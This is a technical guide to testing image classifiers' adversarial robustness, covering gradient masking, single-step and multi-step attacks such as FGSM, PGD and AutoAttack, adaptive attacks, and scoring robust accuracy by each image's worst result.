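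Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units inside the network and is more likely to keep those with large outputs. The original evaluation used only single-step attacks, each along one random gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this ineffective against a randomised network. They averaged ten gradients per step, and also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

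Averaging would improve FGSM and Step-LL too, although they would then need several gradients per image and would no longer strictly be single-step attacks. For Step-LL, the tester should also choose the target class once, from the average probabilities. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have probabilities close to zero, so the least likely class may change from draw to draw. If the target changed with it, the gradients would point towards different classes and partly cancel out.

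### Multi-step adversarial training

Training on PGD images does not hide the gradient in any of these ways. The developer chooses the network's weights θ to minimise the average loss on the worst image that PGD can find:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)}\left[\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x', y)\right].$$

A network that merely bends its loss surface near the original image gains little, because PGD recomputes the gradient as it moves. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed this form of training. They also trained two CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM images for comparison. The table sets those beside a PGD-trained network from *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019), with a budget of about 8 levels throughout:

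| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, simple network | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, wide network | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 75.3% | 47.6% | 41.2% |

Ranking these networks by FGSM accuracy would put the only robust one last. Randomised FGSM would not have helped, because the two FGSM-trained networks still had 90.4% and 95.0% accuracy under it. The 2019 paper reports a similar reversal. Its PGD-trained network did best under PGD, but considerably worse than others under FGSM and on clean images.

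FGSM still overstates the robustness of the PGD-trained network by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 90 points or more for the other two networks. The smaller error fits Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that robustly trained networks can have far fewer linear regions along the path of an FGSM step. With fewer regions, the gradient at the original image better predicts the loss at the end of the step.

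The attacks on the 2019 paper's PGD-trained network also rank in the expected order. White-box PGD did the most damage, followed by white-box FGSM and then the transferred attacks, the most damaging of which left the network with 55.7% accuracy. On the Inception v3 that Tramèr and colleagues trained with Step-LL, by contrast, transferred images did more damage than white-box Step-LL.

Independent tests have supported Madry and colleagues' results. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in the Madry defence and list its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 47% at ε = 0.031. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Athalye and colleagues also examined Na and colleagues' cascade method, which trains on single-step images together with multi-step images from an earlier network. Its accuracy was about 16% at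 ε = 0.015, compared with over 70% for PGD training.

Newer evaluations often leave out FGSM, so it is hard to say how large its error is on current networks. Yu and colleagues, for instance, compare several forms of PGD with AutoAttack on defences from 2021 or earlier. On thirteen of the fifteen CIFAR-10 networks they tested at 8/255, PGD with the ordinary loss left accuracy 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. The gap between FGSM and AutoAttack is probably larger, since PGD is normally stronger than FGSM.

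### Checks for each defence

The Step-LL column rests mostly on its formula, because these studies did not test it in its usual single-step, any-error form.

| Defence | Effect on FGSM | Effect on Step-LL | Check that exposes a false result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely confident softmax | The gradient is wrong or zero | The gradient should survive if the code computes the loss from logits | Count the images with an all-zero gradient, then divide the logits by a constant and repeat the attack |
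| Saturated hidden units | The gradient is zero on most images | Probably the same | Compute the gradient on a copy with less steep units and test the images on the original |
| JPEG compression or denoising | An attack on the bare network loses some of its successes, and an attack through the defence may have no gradient | Unknown for the bare network; the same lack of a gradient through the defence | Use the real transformation in the forward pass and a smooth stand-in in the backward pass |
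| Random resizing, padding or pruning | The step fits one random draw | The same, and the target may change between draws | Average the gradients over many draws, with a fixed target for Step-LL |
| PGD training | Accuracy is somewhat too high | Unknown | Confirm that PGD does more damage than FGSM, and that transferred attacks do less than white-box ones |

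## Which attacks a fair test should include

A defence can make a gradient misleading, zero or random, and no single attack works in all three cases. A fair test therefore combines attacks that fail for different reasons. If one attack fails, the next should rule out a reason for that failure other than robustness.

### Single-step attacks as a first check

The tester can begin with FGSM, Step-LL, R+FGSM and R+Step-LL, which need one gradient each. FGSM and Step-LL use the full budget, while the random-start forms use half of it for the random step. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* used the same split, which exposed many errors that plain Step-LL had missed.

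These four attacks can quickly expose a useless defence or a faulty multi-step attack. A high score under all four is not evidence of robustness, because a collapsed or masked network can also score highly.

*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the evaluation checklist by Carlini and colleagues and restates one item as an instruction not to use FGSM. The original advice is less strict and allows FGSM as long as the evaluation does not rely on it alone.

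### Enough steps and restarts

PGD guards against the conclusion that a classifier is robust when its gradient is misleading only near the original image. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big(x_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big),$$

where the clipping keeps the image within ε of the original and within the valid pixel range. A reasonable start is 100 steps of size ε/4. Of the PGD versions that Croce and Hein compared on 43 defended networks, the one with this step size and a momentum term was most often the strongest.

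An attack with too few steps can make a defence look far better than it is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) criticise one evaluation for running only 20 to 40 steps from a single starting point. They write that repeating the attack from other starting points is often enough to lower accuracy by 10% or more. Five restarts are a common choice.

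More steps do not help if the step size is wrong. Croce and Hein found that the loss under PGD levelled off after a few iterations, except with tiny steps, which gave no better results in the end. Their version, APGD, adjusts the step size itself:

1. It begins with steps of 2ε.
2. At fixed checkpoints, the first after 22% of the iterations, it checks whether at least three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss.
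3. If they did not, or if the best loss has stopped improving since the last checkpoint without a change of step size, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.
4. From the second step on, it mixes a quarter of the previous movement into each new one.

APGD's first step is a form of FGSM, except that APGD may take the gradient at a random point instead of at the original image. The step has size 2ε, which overshoots the limit from anywhere within the budget, so clipping places each pixel value exactly ε from the original, in the direction of the gradient's sign. The remaining iterations correct the errors of this first step.

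APGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 networks. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients, and PGD did best on those with a constant step of 2ε. A tester who suspects masked gradients should therefore try very large steps as well as small ones.

### A loss that does not saturate

An attack with enough steps can still fail if the classifier is so confident that the gradient of its cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein show this on a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel value. PGD hardly worked until they divided the logits by a constant.

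They propose a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, \ldots$, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The numerator measures how far the true class's logit exceeds the largest other logit, and the denominator cancels any factor common to all the logits. For the cat photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the DLR is −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.14 to about two billionths, but the DLR remains −0.5. The DLR becomes positive when the classifier is wrong.

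The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule in Croce and Hein's comparison. Replacing the most reliable version of PGD with APGD lowered average accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00%. Switching APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it further, to 48.53%. The plain logit margin, which is the numerator of DLR, gave 49.46%, but on some networks it left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than DLR did.

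Running PGD with both cross-entropy and DLR is safer than choosing one loss in advance, because the stronger loss depends on the network. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, ran 100-step PGD with several losses on 29 leading networks from RobustBench. On a CIFAR-100 network, DLR left 43.93% accuracy and cross-entropy 48.19%. Cross-entropy was slightly stronger on Swin-L, an ImageNet network, where it left 59.47% accuracy compared with 59.80% for DLR.

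Xie and colleagues' own loss is the difference between two probabilities, $p_{\max} - p_y$, where $p_{\max}$ belongs to the most likely wrong class. With both PGD and APGD it beat the other losses on all 29 networks, by 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points. But its gradient is

$$p_y \nabla_x J(x, y) - p_{\max} \nabla_x J(x, y_{\max}),$$

and both terms vanish when $p_y$ approaches 1. It can therefore saturate on an extremely confident classifier just as cross-entropy does. The leaderboard networks are mostly products of adversarial training, so these results say little about that case. A tester could use this loss as an addition to DLR but should not rely on it to detect masking.

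DLR needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs at least four. With only two classes, the tester can use cross-entropy on rescaled logits.

### Which classes to target

An untargeted attack can stall when several wrong classes pull the image in different directions. A tester can avoid mistaking that stall for robustness by also running separate attacks, each targeting a different wrong class. AutoAttack targets the nine most probable wrong classes for 100 iterations each. Those nine are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 990 more.

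The least likely class is usually a poor target for such an attack, because its logit starts furthest behind. The runner-up starts closest but may respond only weakly to the pixels. On a linear classifier, the budget needed to reach class $j$ depends on both:

$$\varepsilon_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x (z_j - z_y)\|_1}.$$

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) uses nearly the same estimate to rank targets on deep networks. MALT takes the 100 most probable wrong classes, divides each one's logit gap by the length of the corresponding gradient, and runs targeted APGD on the nine classes with the smallest ratios. It uses the gradient's Euclidean length, although the sum of absolute values in the formula above is the exact choice for an L∞ budget.

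The three-class example used earlier to compare FGSM with Step-LL shows the benefit. Its second version has smaller weights for class 2.

| Version | Class | Logit gap | Budget needed | MALT's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, the runner-up | 1 | 0.071 | 0.139 |
| First | 3, the least likely | 3 | 0.150 | 0.283 |
| Second | 2, the runner-up | 1 | 0.286 | 0.555 |
| Second | 3, the least likely | 3 | 0.150 | 0.283 |

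MALT's ratio picks the easier class both times. Always choosing the runner-up, or always choosing the least likely class, is right only once.

On real networks, MALT is only slightly stronger than AutoAttack. Melamed and colleagues tested nine defended networks, and MALT lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On ImageNet, that was one to three extra images out of 5,000. MALT also succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and ran about 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100 and five times faster on ImageNet.

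Two of the ImageNet images that only MALT attacked successfully had target classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, so AutoAttack never tried those classes. Both ranks are still far from the least likely class. When MALT could choose among all 1,000 classes on Swin-L instead of the top 100, accuracy stayed at exactly 59.84%, so at least on that network, considering the least likely class did not strengthen the attack. Step-LL is worth running because it takes little compute and does not use the true label, but a multi-step attack should target classes other than the least likely one.

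### Can one untargeted attack replace nine targeted ones?

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity come close to the strength of nine targeted attacks with one untargeted run. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy to compute APGD's initial gradient and DLR in the main loop. If that initial gradient sets the first step, as in Croce and Hein's algorithm, the attack amounts to FGSM from a random point followed by APGD on the DLR loss. Reversing the order of the losses gave worse results than Variant A on every network where they tried it.

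Before the DLR loop, variant A+ adds a few steps that push the image away from its tenth most probable class. On CIFAR-10, the tenth class is the least likely one, so these steps do roughly the opposite of Step-LL. They still made the attack slightly stronger. Al-Najjar and Jelasity treat them as initialisation and say that the choice of the tenth class needs more analysis.

The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for networks of one design, WideResNet-28-10. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

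| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | Variant A+ | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| SVHN | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

On these four networks, Variant A+ took between a seventh and a fifth as long as the targeted attack. It never beat the targeted attack at this budget, and on SVHN it missed errors on 0.7% of the images. All the networks were robust WideResNets, so the result may not carry over to other designs or to defences with masked gradients. Variant A+ is a good choice for repeated tests during development, but the final test should still include the targeted runs.

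### An attack without gradients

All the attacks described so far fail if the gradient carries no useful information. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an undefended network that rounds its logits very finely. The gradient is then zero or undefined everywhere, but an attacker can still alter the pixels and measure how the logits change.

Square Attack is the usual choice for an attack that doesn't use gradients. It changes the pixels in a random square patch, keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake, and gradually makes the patches smaller. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries, or forward passes, per image. If Square Attack succeeds on images that the gradient attacks failed on, the tester should suspect that the defence masks gradients.

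### AutoAttack and what each component adds

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order and passes on only the images that have survived so far:

1. **APGD-CE** is untargeted APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
2. **APGD-T** is APGD on the targeted DLR loss, once for each of nine classes.
3. **FAB-T** looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine classes. It repeatedly approximates the boundary between two classes as flat and moves towards it.
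4. **Square** is the gradient-free attack.

The first three attacks in AutoAttack use 100 iterations per run. Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance, so a defence's developers cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings, and results from different papers are comparable. They applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks. They propose it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the ultimate attack.

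In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each component contributes. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 on three adversarially trained networks and on one that uses k-winners-take-all, a defence that deliberately destroys gradients. The percentages are the cumulative share of images fooled, with random starting points. The second column gives the maximum number of gradients per image, as counted by Melamed and colleagues.

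| Attacks so far | Gradients | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 100 | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| and APGD-T | 1,000 | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 76.7% |
| and FAB-T | 1,900 | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 76.7% |
| and Square | 1,900 | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 86.3% |

FAB-T fooled one network on one additional image. Square had no additional successes on the three adversarially trained networks but added almost ten percentage points on the fourth. Random starting points and averaging over random transformations changed the results for the adversarially trained networks by at most a few images.

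The order of the attacks affects these numbers. FAB-T runs only on the images that APGD-T failed on, so the table shows that FAB-T adds little after APGD-T but doesn't show how strong it is on its own.

Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on ordinary robust networks and saving the full set for cases where the tester suspects masking. On the WideResNet, this cut the average number of passes per image from 6,683 to 1,440. But the tester may have no reason to suspect masking until Square has exposed it. A compromise that is still faster than the full set is to drop FAB-T and run Square on a few hundred of the surviving images.

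### Faster alternatives

AutoAttack can be very slow. Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), estimate that it needs 115 and 177 hours on a single V100 GPU to test the top two CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench.

Their own attack temporarily exceeds the perturbation budget, ε. In each cycle of 30 iterations, it allows larger perturbations for the first ten, initially up to 1.5ε, and then tightens the limit again. This can move the attack past a point where it would otherwise get stuck. At every iteration, it also clips a copy of the image to the true budget and counts a success only if that copy fools the network. With up to 150 iterations per target and five restarts, it fooled 95 of 105 networks on more images than AutoAttack did, using about one-sixteenth as many backward passes.

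Xie and colleagues combine an attack based on their probability loss with targeted APGD. On all 29 networks, the pair lowered accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure, in about a quarter of the time. They also ran a sequence of 17 attacks on the top ten CIFAR-10 networks. On nine of them, the sequence lowered accuracy to at most 0.18 points below AutoAttack's figure. On the tenth, a mixture of classifiers, it found errors on another 0.99% of the images. AutoAttack is therefore close to the best that known attacks can do on most leading networks, but not all.

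MALT and these two methods are faster partly because they leave out Square. The evidence for them also comes from RobustBench's robust networks, where Melis and colleagues found that Square hardly matters. They are good replacements for AutoAttack's gradient attacks, but not for the gradient-free part of the test.

### The case for single-step transferred attacks

A fair test should also include a transferred attack, which uses adversarial images made on another network. Without one, a tester might conclude that no adversarial examples exist when the white-box attacks only failed to find them. The Inception v3 trained on Step-LL made more errors on images transferred from another network than on white-box Step-LL images made on the model itself, which revealed gradient masking.

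FGSM is useful here because its adversarial images transfer well between networks, as Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 with four undefended Inception networks at ε = 16. The transfer rate in the table covers only images that the first network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, while the last column covers all 1,000 attacked images.

| Attack | Error rate on the network it was made on | Transfer rate to another network | Error rate on another network, all images |
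|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Basic iterative | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iter-LL | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

FGSM's advantage over the basic iterative method is smaller in the last column, between 1 and 10 percentage points depending on the pair, because the basic method fools the first network more often, even though its images transfer less often. Iter-LL remains far behind. The Inception v3 networks misclassify about 22% of clean images, so transferred Iter-LL images caused few additional errors. The last column is the relevant one for a robustness test, because the tester wants to find as many errors as possible and has no reason to discard images that failed to fool the first network.

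Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM only with plain multi-step attacks, which were not designed to transfer. Later researchers have designed multi-step attacks that are. *Logit Margin Matters*, for example, adjusts the gap between the target's logit and the others so that targeted images transfer better. The 2016 ranking may not hold against such attacks, so a fair test should include both FGSM images and images from a recent transfer method.

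Transferred attacks are rarely strong enough on their own. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. Training a second network with the same design doesn't solve this, because networks with different random starting weights can represent images very differently. Transfer works best when the attacker can turn the defended network into a nearly identical one that is easier to attack.

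### Where a fixed suite is not enough

An adaptive attack keeps the tester from calling a defence robust when standard attacks fail only because they target the wrong thing. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all had already faced attacks that the defences' developers called adaptive. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, for example, lists Carlini and Wagner's standard attack as adaptive, although it also includes an attack designed for its own model.

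A standard suite of attacks can fall far short against k-winners-take-all, a defense in which each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can therefore switch many units on or off. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance. Their plots of the loss near clean images showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient describes only the current stretch, which can be much narrower than the perturbation budget.

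They averaged the gradient estimates from 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. This attack reduced accuracy from the developers' claimed 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained version, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. In Melis and colleagues' study, AutoAttack left the k-winners-take-all network with up to 13.7% accuracy. The two groups may have tested different versions of the network, but the gap suggests that even Square misses many of its errors.

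Testing other defences requires an attack with a different goal rather than a better gradient. *The Odds are Odd* adds noise to each image and rejects it if the logits shift suspiciously. This easily catches standard attacks. PGD produces images that are misclassified with abnormally high confidence, while attacks that minimise the change produce images so close to a decision boundary that noise moves them back across it. The paper claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at 8/255.

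Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to make the attacked image produce the same logits:

$$\min_{x'} \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

The classifier was then as confident about the altered image as about a normal one. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. Averaging the attack's objective over the noise reduced detection to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejected normal images. None of AutoAttack's four attacks accounts for a detector.

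Some defences fail against simpler attacks. One defence passed its logits through log(exp(y)), which changes nothing mathematically but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Removing the function broke the defence. A classifier based on a generative model varied so much in its answers that it misclassified the same unaltered MNIST digit 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the digit repeatedly.

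Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Their general procedure gives a tester somewhere to start:

1. Read the paper and the code, and work out which part of the defence stops existing attacks.
2. Attack the whole defence by gradient descent if it is differentiable. If it has many parts, look for the one or two that matter and target those.
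3. Choose a loss that is easy to optimise and for which a higher value always means a stronger attack.
4. If the attack fails, find out why and change the loss or the optimisation method. Add complexity only when a simpler attack has failed.

### A minimal suite and a full suite

The minimal suite below suits an ordinary adversarially trained classifier with no detector, randomness or unusual layers. Any new kind of defence needs the full suite. The numbers are maximums per image, because testing on an image can stop as soon as one attack fools the classifier.

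| Attack | Starting settings | Gradients | Minimal | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, Step-LL and their random-start forms | Full budget; half of it for the random step | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| AutoAttack | Standard version | 1,900 | Yes | Yes |
| APGD with DLR | 1,000 iterations, 5 restarts | 5,000 | No | Yes |
| Targeted APGD with MALT's ranking | 100 candidates, 9 targets, 100 iterations each | 1,000 | No | Yes, with more than ten classes |
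| Transferred FGSM and PGD | 3 source networks, 1 and 100 steps | 303, on the source networks | No | Yes |
| Adaptive attack | At least 100 steps, designed for the defence | 100 or more | No | Yes |

The minimal suite needs about 1,900 gradients per image and the full one about 8,200, not counting the adaptive attack. Square adds 5,000 forward passes per image to both. The amount of computation the adaptive attack needs depends on the defence, and the one against k-winners-take-all needed two million gradient estimates per image. The long APGD run checks whether 100 iterations were enough, so the tester can limit it to a random sample of the surviving images. If it finds no new errors in the sample, running it on the rest is unlikely to change the result much.

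## How to run, score and report the test

Even a good suite of attacks gives the wrong answer if the model changes between runs, the attack code is faulty or the tester averages the results. Working in a fixed order guards against these mistakes:

1. State the threat model and ε.
2. Freeze the model and choose the test images.
3. Try the attack code on an undefended classifier.
4. Run the suite.
5. Score each image by its worst result.
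6. Look for results that working attacks could not produce. If there are any, repair the attack and run it again.
7. Report the score with everything another tester needs to repeat the test.

### Preparing the test

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In most tests with FGSM and Step-LL, the attacker wants any wrong answer, has white-box access, and can change the image within an L∞ budget. Carlini and colleagues insist on a precise threat model because nobody can disprove a claim of robustness that doesn't specify these conditions. The tester also has to keep to the threat model in the claim. Breaking a classifier at ε = 16 does not refute a claim about ε = 8, though the result may still be worth knowing.

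The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A developer may keep a small amount of information secret, such as the random numbers the defence draws for each image, if that information is easy to replace and impossible to work out from the classifier's outputs. A defence that adds the same secret vector to every output fails this condition, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

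The tester saves one copy of the weights, preprocessing and code, and runs every attack on that copy, because combined results from different checkpoints wouldn't describe any single classifier. If the developer chooses a checkpoint by its accuracy under attack, that accuracy has to be measured on separate validation images, since choosing the best score on the test images would inflate the reported result. The tester should draw the test images at random before running any attack, and keep those that the classifier already gets wrong.

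Running the attacks on an undefended classifier tests the code. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran 100 steps of PGD on an undefended WideResNet at ε = 8/255, and accuracy on 100 images fell to 0%. PGD code that leaves much higher accuracy on a similar network probably has a fault. FGSM and Step-LL may not reach 0%, so a small classifier with known answers, such as the earlier three-class example, is a better test of their code.

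Carlini and colleagues also suggest attacking the network after removing its defence. Developers often make other changes to compensate for a defence's side effects, and the tester should leave those in place. If the network still seems robust, those changes are probably interfering with the attack. The tester should also try any attack designed for the test on a defence that other researchers have already broken.

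### Catching failures during the run

For each image and attack, the tester should save the altered image and use the frozen model to confirm any success, after checking that the change stayed within the budget. When an attack fails, the way it ran often shows why. Pintor and colleagues describe six kinds of failure, each with an automatic check:

| Failure | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the code returns an error | Use a smooth stand-in in the backward pass, or compute the loss from the logits |
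| Unstable loss | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over nearby points or over the defence's random draws |
| Lost success | The last image fails, but an earlier one fooled the classifier | Return the best image instead of the last |
| Unfinished attack | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a different step size |
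| Attack on the wrong model | The image fools a simplified copy but not the real classifier | Attack the whole defence |
| Trapped attack | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

The researchers run the first two checks on ten images before the main attack, because either problem would make the full run useless. After the main attack, they check for lost successes, unfinished attacks and attacks on the wrong model, and repeat the attack on the affected images. If an attack still fails with no sign of a fault, they remove the limit on ε for ten images.

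Many libraries implement PGD in a way that can miss successful attacks. Pintor and colleagues found that the four most widely used Python libraries for these attacks all returned the last image, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. On a k-winners-take-all network, this hid successes on 23% of the images. FGSM and Step-LL produce only one image per input, so they cannot lose an earlier success. AutoAttack has a related problem because it returns the original image when it fails. A tester who transfers its output to another classifier will therefore submit many unaltered images.

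To decide whether an attack has finished, the researchers record the best loss so far, $\hat L^{(i)}$, at each step $i$ and compute

$$D = \frac{\left|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-10)}\right|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps. They treat the attack as unfinished if $D$ is 1% or more. Carlini and colleagues recommend a simpler test, which is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack breaks more images. Either test could have exposed the original evaluation of a defence based on a diverse ensemble of networks. Ten steps of PGD left 48% accuracy, but 100 steps left 0%.

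Pintor and colleagues repaired the attacks on seven defences in this way. The original attacks had left the defences with between 32% and 95% accuracy, and the repaired ones left them with between 0% and 9%. Two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network, triggered none of the checks. But the researchers mostly chose defences whose original evaluations they already knew to be wrong, so the results show that the checks detect familiar failures but are weaker evidence that they would detect new ones. The researchers also caution that a different attack may still succeed when no check is triggered.

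### Why an image must survive every attack

One successful attack proves that a classifier is not robust on an image, however many other attacks fail. The tester should therefore count an image as robust only if the classifier gets the original right and also gets it right after every attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \in A} c_i(a).$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, and $c_i(a)$ is 1 if the classifier is right on image $i$ after attack $a$ and 0 otherwise. The set $A$ contains every attack and "no change", so an image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack still counts as wrong even if an attack corrects the mistake.

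In the following invented example, a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 unaltered images right, and the tester runs four attacks on those 850:

| Attack | Images broken | Images still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 300 | 550 | 55% |
| Step-LL | 280 | 570 | 57% |
| PGD | 400 | 450 | 45% |
| Transferred attack | 250 | 600 | 60% |
| Any of the four | 470 | 380 | 38% |

The average accuracy over the four attacks is 54.25%, and the worst single attack leaves 45%. The true score is 38%, because 70 of the images that survived PGD were misclassified under another attack. Adding a fifth attack that fails on every image would raise the average to 60.4% but leave the true score at 38%.

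The tester has to keep a record for each image, because the 38% can't be calculated from the four separate accuracies. If the 400 images that PGD broke included every image the other attacks broke, the score would be 45%. If the attacks overlapped as little as possible, they could have broken all 850 images, for a score of 0%.

The uncertainty from testing only 1,000 images is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{1000}} \approx 0.03,$$

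which gives a 95% interval of 35% to 41%. With 100 images it would be about ±10 points. The interval covers only the luck of the draw in choosing images. It makes no allowance for adversarial examples that all four attacks missed, so the classifier's actual robust accuracy could be well below 35%.

The gap between the worst single attack and the combined score is usually smaller when the suite includes a strong attack. Carlini and colleagues concede that this gap is often very small. Xie and colleagues ran a sequence of 17 attacks on ten networks. The 16 attacks after the first lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on nine of the networks, but by 1.36 points on the tenth. The tester can't know in advance how large the gap will be for a given network.

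Scoring by the worst result needs an adjustment if the classifier is randomized, because every attack gives it another chance to fail by luck. A classifier that gets an image wrong 5% of the time, whatever the perturbation, has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 attacks. To avoid this, the tester can classify each altered image several times and decide beforehand how many failures count as a success for the attack.

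### The 2017 NIPS competition

A competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, shows how much an average can hide a weakness. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports a final round with 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. The organisers used 5,000 secret images and set ε at 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels for each batch of 100. They clipped the attacked images to stay within ε, so no team could exceed it.

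They ranked defences by average accuracy over all the attacks that ran successfully. Afterwards they also calculated each defence's accuracy under the single attack that hurt it most:

| Place | Team or network | Average accuracy | Worst single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
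| 56 | Ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, supplied by the organisers | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defence, which used a neural network to remove adversarial noise, misclassified almost nine in ten images under one attack. The defence in 24th place had the best worst-case score. Judging from the published point totals, 145 attacks counted towards the average. If a defence kept 96% accuracy against 144 of them and 11.8% against the other, its average would fall by only 0.6 percentage points.

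Even the 11.8% overstates robustness, because it comes from one attack applied to every image. If the organisers had scored each image by its worst result across all 145 attacks, the figure would have been the same or lower.

The ensemble-trained network in the last row won the opening round with 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then released it, which let other teams compute white-box attacks on it. The attacks and images also differed between rounds, so the release may not explain the whole fall to 77.3%.

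FGSM, which the organisers supplied as a baseline attack, placed 44th in the untargeted track. It caused errors on 34.6% of images on average across the defences, compared with 78.2% for the winning attack. FGSM took 17 seconds per batch, and the winner took 423.

### Warning signs and what to do about them

Some results would be impossible if every attack found the worst image within its budget, so seeing one indicates that at least one attack has missed errors. Most of the results listed below come from Carlini and colleagues' checklist, and training against single-step attacks can cause all of them.

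| Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats a multi-step attack | Plot the multi-step attack's loss at each step for a few images. If it keeps moving the wrong way, try smaller steps and check the sign and the clipping. |
| A transferred attack beats the white-box attacks | List the images that only the transferred attack breaks and look for what they have in common. Start a white-box attack from the transferred versions, and try another loss and a gradient-free attack. |
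| A random start finds many more errors | Stop relying on plain FGSM and Step-LL. Run a multi-step attack from at least ten random points. |
| Accuracy rises with ε | Count an image broken at a small ε as broken at every larger one. Then run a multi-step attack at each ε. |
| A very large ε does not reduce accuracy to chance level | Count the images with a zero gradient and change the loss. Do not publish a score at the normal ε until the attack works at the large one. |

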